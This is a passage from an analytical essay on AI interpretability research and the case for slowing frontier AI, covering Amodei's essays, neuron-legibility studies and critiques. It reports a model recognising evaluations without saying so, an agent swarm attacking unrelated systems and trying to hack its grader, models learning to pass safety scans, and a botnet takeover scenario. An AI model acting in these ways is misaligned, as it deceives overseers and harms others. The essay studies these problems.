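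So they test its behaviour, but Amodei thinks testing is least effective at finding the most important faults. The only way to find a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into bypassing its safeguards, is to try prompts, and there are far too many to try them all. He compares looking for deceit by questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody would rely on it.

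Clean tests can only put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, even if the model isn't deceptive. If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. A million clean tests therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above three in a million. A service with a billion daily requests could still fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

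There is now some reason to doubt the last assumption. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They corroborated their audit findings with independent methods. If a model behaved differently because of this belief, the failure rate above would be meaningless, though the belief alone does not show that it did. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help for much longer either. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models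 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The remaining premise is that a given fault does more harm in a more capable system. In 2025 Amodei had only a forecast to offer, that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes an actual case, which it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

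These premises make a good case for something better than behavioural tests, but they give weaker support for recovering a model's algorithms in particular, and the incident fits that goal poorly. In 2025 Amodei had written that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. In 2026 he was moved instead by the growing speed of AI progress and an attack that people could see from the outside. His defenders can answer that such evidence arrives only after the model has acted, which is too late if the first serious failure is a very large one.

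### The race, the scan and the 2027 aim

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and in 2025 he thought interpretability was behind. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If he was right, the features found were at most about 3 per cent of the total.

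He compares the tool he wants to an MRI scan. It would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

Amodei adds in a footnote that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of the scan. Researchers judge a network on a test set of examples it has never trained on, because a network can learn to do well on whatever it trains on. Similarly, a model trained to produce clean scans might learn to pass the scan while still having the problems the scan is meant to detect.

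He also warns against using the scan too often in one production run, for reasons a hypothetical example can show. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a model with a hidden fault, and the scan misses one faulty model in ten but never flags a sound one. A developer that scans one model, and abandons it if it fails, releases a faulty model 5 per cent of the time. If the developer instead keeps retraining until a model passes, the chance rises to 9 per cent, because 5 of every 55 models that pass are faulty. It would be higher still if the changes between attempts happened to make faults harder for the scan to detect.

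Amodei writes in the essay that he would "bet strongly" on a true MRI for AI existing within five to ten years, which means by 2030 to 2035. But the most powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before such a tool. Anthropic therefore set itself the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei proposed three measures to help interpretability mature before truly powerful AI arrives. He wanted companies, universities and independent researchers to put more work into it. He wanted governments to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he opposed making the tests themselves compulsory because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China. Only the chip controls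 would gain any time. Amodei thought they could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that those countries could use part of it to advance interpretability before building truly powerful AI. He strongly doubted that companies within those countries would slow down for one another.

Seventeen months later, he asked for just that. In the September essay, he says that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that interpretability is one of four areas Amodei says would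 benefit from the extra time. The others are alignment, testing and what he calls operational excellence, which includes monitoring and keeping training environments clean.

Critics doubt that the lead over competitors is long enough to allow for a sufficient slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's own lead would likely be under a month.

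The aim of "reliably" detecting "most model problems" by 2027 still looks some way off, and it has only about a year left even if "by 2027" includes 2027. The best sign of progress is that interpretability is now used in real audits. It helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI agents with their method were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. But these are case studies and a benchmark with a planted fault, and neither gives a detection rate for faults that models acquire by themselves. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate that rate, since knowing whether a method detects most problems would require a list of all of them. Meanwhile, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from full understanding to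 nearer-term safety work.

### How much should wait

People who hold the mildest form of this view want only more researchers and funding for interpretability. Olah has pursued this research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the April essay is mostly an appeal for others to join him. Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more and invites neuroscientists to switch fields. He also complains of resistance in universities, citing reports that a leading machine-learning conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for flimsy reasons. Some money is going into the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership.

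A stronger version of this view makes understanding a condition of use. Amodei points out that the law already requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, suggested a broader rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. Amodei also leans toward this view in the April essay, where he writes that scans will probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

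In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a later essay from November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. None of the five mentions understanding how models work. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and partly on whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". A model that nobody understands could pass that test if nothing in it had yet looked wrong, but it would fail a rule that required developers to show first how it works.

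It is hard to find anyone who holds the strictest version of this view, that developers should train nothing larger until they can explain the models they already have. Conjecture, a London AI company, came close in February 2023, when it proposed that developers stop building ever more powerful opaque systems and instead build ones that reason in steps people can follow. It called this approach cognitive emulation, and the idea is related to models that are interpretable by design. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asks for at least as much delay. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. His stated reason, though, is that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he doesn't make explaining today's networks a condition for continuing.

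A strict rule would need a threshold, and a demanding threshold would be very restrictive. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for a quarter of the prompts they tried on a small model from 2024, so a rule that required such explanations for most prompts would have stopped developers at that model.

Amodei raises a different problem, that waiting at the wrong moment may teach researchers little. He thinks the public call for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not scheme or act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He seems right about dangerous behaviour but too dismissive of work on methods. Researchers could have used extra time in 2023 to develop their tools, since Anthropic did not publish a sparse autoencoder for a commercial model until May 2024.

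### Technologies that people used before understanding them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before there was a science of thermodynamics. If people had waited to understand how they worked, both would have come much later. Speaking to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they don't fully understand. We judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably under real conditions. Kapoor added that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require anyone to examine its internals.

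Amodei partly concedes this. He lists economies, snowflakes and the human brain as things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and sometimes control anyway. He thinks AI is different because of how much autonomy the systems will have and how central they will be to the economy and national security. This argument depends on high stakes, so it gives little reason to delay a low-stakes model, such as one that drafts emails.

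A better reply is that drug trials are informative because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial, so it acts the same way there as it does at home. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so, which suggests that a language model may not behave as consistently. Past reliability is weak evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested. A related objection applies to filters, which catch only outputs that look harmful.

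This reply supports a narrower version of the argument. Not knowing how a model works justifies delay where failures would be severe and the model might behave differently under test. In those cases, developers most urgently need to detect a few particular things, such as whether the model thinks it is being watched, and they might manage that long before they could state the model's algorithms.

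### Whether explanation speeds up capability

Some people accept all of this and still worry that the research will make matters worse, because engineers who know how networks work can build better ones. This happened on a small scale in 2022, when Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a language-model architecture called H3. They did so partly by asking what it would need to perform a copying task from research on induction heads, though H3 did not displace the transformer.

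If an insight from interpretability cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a fifth, then with training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would reach each level of performance about seven weeks sooner. Several such insights would add up, but each is a one-time gain, whereas a method that reliably found hidden faults would be useful on every later model.

Commerce may be the more important route. Amodei writes that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they can't set limits on its errors, and that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. If Anthropic succeeds, it will sell more AI and can afford to train larger models. He has also told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the work had no commercial value for roughly its first four years and that some value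 was just beginning to appear. This suggests that the effect was small until recently but is growing.

The objection is strongest against the mildest form of the view, which would speed up research without slowing anything else. Limits on scaling would weaken the objection, but only if they restricted what models can do. If they capped only compute, better design would be the main way left to make progress, and knowledge of how networks work would become more useful to anyone trying to get around the cap.

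### Advocates who also scale

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that Dario Amodei, who is calling for restraint, runs the company that is winning the race. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In an accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf writes that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He does agree with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse.

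Anthropic's main reply is that stopping alone would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards good practice. When recruits join because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits to a "real tension", since "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

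A further defence is that researchers can study dangerous behaviour only in models capable of it, so somebody has to build them. This is partly true. Nobody could have found evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 without access to the model. But Nanda, Wang and Dunefsky and their colleagues worked on small networks, and Amodei himself tells academics that many parts of the field don't need huge computing resources. When researchers do need a frontier model, they need access to its internals, which they can have without working for a company trying to build the next one.

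Whether Amodei's position is consistent depends on which version of the view he holds. A company can lead in scaling and still move people and money into explanation, as Anthropic did for years without much to gain. It can't consistently also believe that nobody should train larger models until people understand the present ones, but Amodei has never said that. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The difficult case lies between these two, where a company promises to release only what it understands well enough and also decides what is enough. Amodei has conceded something close to this about Anthropic's risk reports, in a passage quoted by Ball: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy is the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work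 inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank.

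## The view that networks are legible and explanation can catch up

The case for waiting rests partly on a belief that explanation is slow because researchers must first untangle a network's parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire argued that the parts are much less tangled than he and most of the field had thought. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts the standard example of polysemanticity.

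Cammarata claims that people can read a network's own neurons, and the circuits they form, without first converting them into something else. He does not claim that every neuron has only one job. If he is right, explaining a model would take less work, because researchers would not have to train a transcoder or question whether a replacement model is faithful to the original. Cammarata calls his claim a working hypothesis and his 26,000-word essay informal.

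### Two famous examples reread

The cat-and-car neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers had studied it with feature visualisation, which starts from a meaningless picture and repeatedly adjusts it to raise a neuron's activation. This method can mislead. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the artificial pictures picked up whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the process closer to how real photographs activate the network, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most.

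They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it covers things the old label left out and explains what turns the neuron off.

The other example had more influence on theory. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector feeding into a set of neurons that seemed to respond to dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it back. *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. As 高 describes the new account, the supposed dog neurons detect an object that faces the camera and has two matching sides.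 They looked like dog neurons because the training set has far more dogs than cars. Their output feeds the circuits for classifying both cars and dogs.

These corrections remove the best-known evidence for superposition in image models. They do not affect Elhage and colleagues' results on toy networks, and we can infer little from them about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of a photograph.

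### Retraining the image model

The other reason for pessimism was that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he added later architectural improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

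He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have several for particular kinds of car. This result doesn't fit the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, which would have made the smallest versions the most confusing.

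高 describes a harsher test, in which one early layer was cut from 480 neurons to 10 and the network was retrained from scratch. The signal had to pass through this layer. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them, which detected curves and rings, replaced ten separate curve detectors.

The squeeze is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Superposition helps only when features are rarely active, and curves occur in nearly every photograph, so the theory may predict little superposition in a layer that detects them. The 300-fold comparison is stronger evidence because it includes the last layer, whose neurons respond to particular kinds of object, and any one kind is absent from most pictures. However, the comparison covers only image classifiers, and Cammarata himself judged which neurons were legible.

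### How a neuron comes to have offshoots

Many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata attributes this to "recursive generalization" rather than to networks packing unrelated things together. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and from there to something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", spread to "diy", and then spread to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

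The idea would be too flexible if it allowed any chain of associations, since a resourceful person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. 高, for example, gets from rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of dogs in a field. Cammarata's best defence is that he has watched neurons grow during training, because a chain recorded as it formed is much better evidence than one made up afterwards.

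Even so, a recorded history needs a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An equivalent check here would count how often people find a sensible "main job" for units in an untrained network.

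### What a pole is, and what the audit counted

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles. A ReLU neuron can only output zero or a positive number, but most recent language models, including the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, use a different kind of neuron called SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

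When g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, so the activation a is 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3, SiLU(g) is only −0.14, and the same values of u give activations of −0.28 and 0.28. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is strongly active, and u mostly controls the sign. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so a negative activation subtracts some amount of w.

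A pole is one of these two signs. A neuron might have a strong positive activation on one subject and a strong negative activation on another, and a count of poles treats these as two units. (InceptionV1 uses ReLU neurons, so there the negative pole is whatever pushes the sum furthest below the threshold.)

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standard of success have all changed since then, so the gap between 1.7 and 90 per cent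 doesn't show how much cleaner networks have become.

The share of whole neurons with a single job must be lower than 90 per cent. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons, and even those neurons could have two jobs, one for each pole. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent of poles is also a large number. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the remainder is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

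Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the 90 per cent figure. It depends on what counts as one job, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two, and even more on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were something other than arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but those samples were small.

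IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose work on modular addition appears above, thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what counts as readable. For example, "the *Titanic*" is a readable label for the *Titanic* neuron, but predicting all of the neuron's activations would require a longer one.

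Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells the idea that companies can understand and edit their models. The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. But Goodfire's commercial interest does not clearly favour neurons over other methods, because the company benefits if any method makes models understandable. The venture firm Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduced Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, as someone whose team had "successfully disentangled" superposition, and Goodfire lists an August 2025 paper that attributes adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network, to superposition.

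### Removing nine-tenths of the activations

The more rigorous evidence came in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. They reasoned that neurons could be bad units in three ways. Single neurons might have no identifiable role, their strongest activations might be too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

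They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest activations among the chosen experts' neurons and set the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3 per cent and the bottom 3 per cent. This partly justifies Cammarata's habit of judging neurons by their strong activations, because the model depends less on the weak ones.

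It is less clear whether 2.9 per cent is small. The corrected scaling formula predicts a loss 2.9 per cent above Chinchilla's for a model with less than half the parameters, less than half the data and nearly six times less training compute. The formula wasn't fitted to Qwen, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the weak activations may together contain a good deal of what the model learned. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone can understand the remaining neurons, since a network could rely on very few neurons at a time and still be unreadable.

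inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raises several problems with the measurement. The experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but it left untouched a further "shared" expert that processes every token. Once those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. The figures also come from a single model, and in tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rises as models grow.

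Neurons can also look selective because of the router, the component that chooses an expert for each token. An expert that receives mostly legal text will have neurons that appear to respond only to legal terms. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

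### Grouping a neuron's activations by what they do

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues took each of its strong activations and traced which earlier components had caused it and which later neurons used its output. They call this small network of causes and effects a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes", which sort activations by what the neuron is doing, regardless of the subject of the text.

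Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they found only a few modes even in those.

This is a better way to count a neuron's jobs than reading a list of texts, because it is based on what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Researchers still have to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode, and a looser standard would produce fewer modes and make neurons look cleaner. The study compares neurons with random directions in activation space, the kind of check Méloux and colleagues want.

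### Whether the descriptions predict anything

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. They then tested what another model, the judge, could do with the descriptions.

In the detection test, a judge used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "western US states". If half the test passages mention Colorado, and 2 per cent of the random ones mention another western state, the wrong description still scores 99 per cent. A high score therefore shows that the description has the right general subject, but the test would have to include near misses, such as articles about Utah,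 to show that it has the right boundaries.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced it with the activations that the judge predicted, token by token, from the description alone. This reversed 73 per cent of the reversible damage. If 80 per cent of the damage were reversible, for example, that would be 58 per cent of the total. The result is causal evidence, since the network had to use the predicted activations, but the test covers only strong activations. It also replaced one neuron at a time, so it does not show that the network would still work if descriptions replaced all its neurons together. The errors could add up, as they did over successive layers in Anthropic's replacement models.

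The judge also used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents had evidently found what activates a neuron most strongly, but this does not rule out rarer causes that nobody thought to write about.

### The texts used in the tests

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) addresses those rarer causes. The original reason for looking inside models was to foresee bad behaviour in untested situations. Results from ordinary text may not apply there, so testingthewaters wants neuron descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and puzzles with patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also have to do better than a guess made by reading the prompt.

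Examining a neuron on ordinary text can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens, or 100 million times, and in 1,000 of those cases it does something dangerous and unrelated to its main job. Someone who examined 1,000 of its strong activations at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one dangerous case, and the neuron would look clean by any published percentage.

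The text-writing test partly answers the objection, because it used text from outside the corpus. But the judge wrote that text from the agents' existing descriptions, so the test was likely to confirm jobs they already knew about. The same objection applies to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, because their features also depend on the text used to train them. It is therefore a reason for caution about every method, not a reason to prefer features to neurons.

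### What neurons write

Two studies from outside Goodfire support part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, observe that most earlier research labelled neurons by what activates them. They also examined the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to read it as a concept.

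One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and on one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. On both questions, it makes the output "John" more likely. An automatic description of the neuron's activations doesn't reveal this connection between two otherwise unrelated subjects. The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, although it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

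Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three common objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. The second is that the same concept may look different in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

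A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so some consistency in what it writes is guaranteed. The finding is that the vector usually makes sense to a person. The qualification "at once" is important, because a neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would still meet the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers test neurons as safety tools.

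The other study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), began at the research laboratory Transluce, which released it in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be impossibly large. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features. They then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons and used it to find circuits that affect the model's output on several tasks. This removes one practical reason for training sparse autoencoders, whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

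### Where superposition may remain

Individual neurons may be easy to interpret even if the residual stream that connects them is not. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and all 36,864 write into a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so most of the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that compression happens in the residual stream, which needs it much more than the MLPs do. Linsefors also thinks that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, of the kind that made a French recipe look like a legal citation in the pentagon example, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. On this view, both sides of the dispute have been partly right, but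 about different parts of the network.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to agree, at least about the tools. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other methods for the residual stream and attention.

Even within a layer, single neurons are not always the best units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in a layer. The combinations gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it has the same kind of flaws. But he concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations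 of neurons matter.

### From labelled neurons to an algorithm

Some readers received the essay as a turning point in the history of science. Others were much less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts is himself an interpretability researcher, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he wrote as one of those whose work others too often dismiss.

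Potts's word "hunch" describes the October essay better than the November study, which includes measurements. But the rest of his objection is harder to answer, because a label for every neuron would not describe the model's algorithm. Labels for the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would not have shown how its parallel paths combine, and the GPT-2 circuit for names consists mostly of attention heads, which neuron labels don't cover.

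Cammarata finds 90 per cent of poles legible, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group, puts understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01 per cent. The figures differ because Cammarata's counts labels and Hilton's concerns how the labelled parts work together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that his good news has limits and is not a full solution. If he is right about neurons, researchers can skip training a second network and hand much of the labelling to AI agents. They would still have to work out how the neurons and attention heads combine, and test each account on the model itself.

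## The view that complete explanation is the wrong goal

Some people doubt that researchers should try to work out how all the parts of a large network combine. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, thinks large networks are too complex to explain from the bottom up. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent years attempting such explanations and now thinks it can do more good by applying an incomplete understanding to particular safety problems.

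### The argument from complexity

A few weeks after Amodei's essay on an MRI for AI, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that studying individual neurons and circuits would not produce such a tool. They class AI models as complex systems, like the weather, living things and human minds, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't trace each molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. People can't fully explain even their own choices. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often couldn't say why, because many small influences shaped the decision.

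Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more precise argument about length. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about one paragraph, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A short account might still cover the usual cases, but it would leave out the exceptions, where they expect much of the danger.

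The modular addition network's 227,000 parameters take up about 900 kilobytes at four bytes each, while a description of its rotation method and five frequencies fits in one kilobyte. But a programmer could replace that network with a single line of code, as the argument predicts. Nobody knows a short program for recognising pedestrians or writing essays, so explanations of large models will probably be long.

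A long explanation can still be useful. No engineer remembers all the code of an operating system, yet engineers repair it by reading the relevant part. They can do this because programmers deliberately limit how the parts affect one another. Training imposes no such limits, and this seems a more serious problem than the length of an explanation, because someone who has read the apparently relevant part of a network can't be sure that another part won't change the result.

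### Weather, cells and minds

Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and random variation in an average over N independent parts is roughly 1/√N of the variation in one part. For the litre of air, that is about six parts in a trillion, so a forecaster who knows the temperature and pressure loses almost nothing by ignoring the individual molecules. Training, by contrast, makes neurons different from one another. Researchers changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento by swapping its Texas features for California ones, and an average over the whole layer would have hidden the difference between those features.

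Weather forecasting is also mechanistic. Meteorologists calculate how parcels of air push on one another, using equations that follow from Newton's laws. They still look for causes, but in units larger than molecules, so their success is an argument for finding the right units.

In biology, detailed mechanisms explain some diseases much better than others. In the 1950s, biologists traced sickle-cell disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin, which nobody could have discovered by studying only whole patients. In type 2 diabetes, hundreds of genetic variants each make a slight difference, and a list of them explains little about any one patient. Some faults in AI models may have a compact cause, like sickle-cell disease, while others may have many small causes, like diabetes.

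Psychology is the least encouraging comparison for anyone worried about deception, because people do only slightly better than chance at judging from behaviour whether someone is lying. Researchers who study networks have a large advantage, since they can record every activation and rerun the same input with one thing changed.

### The track record

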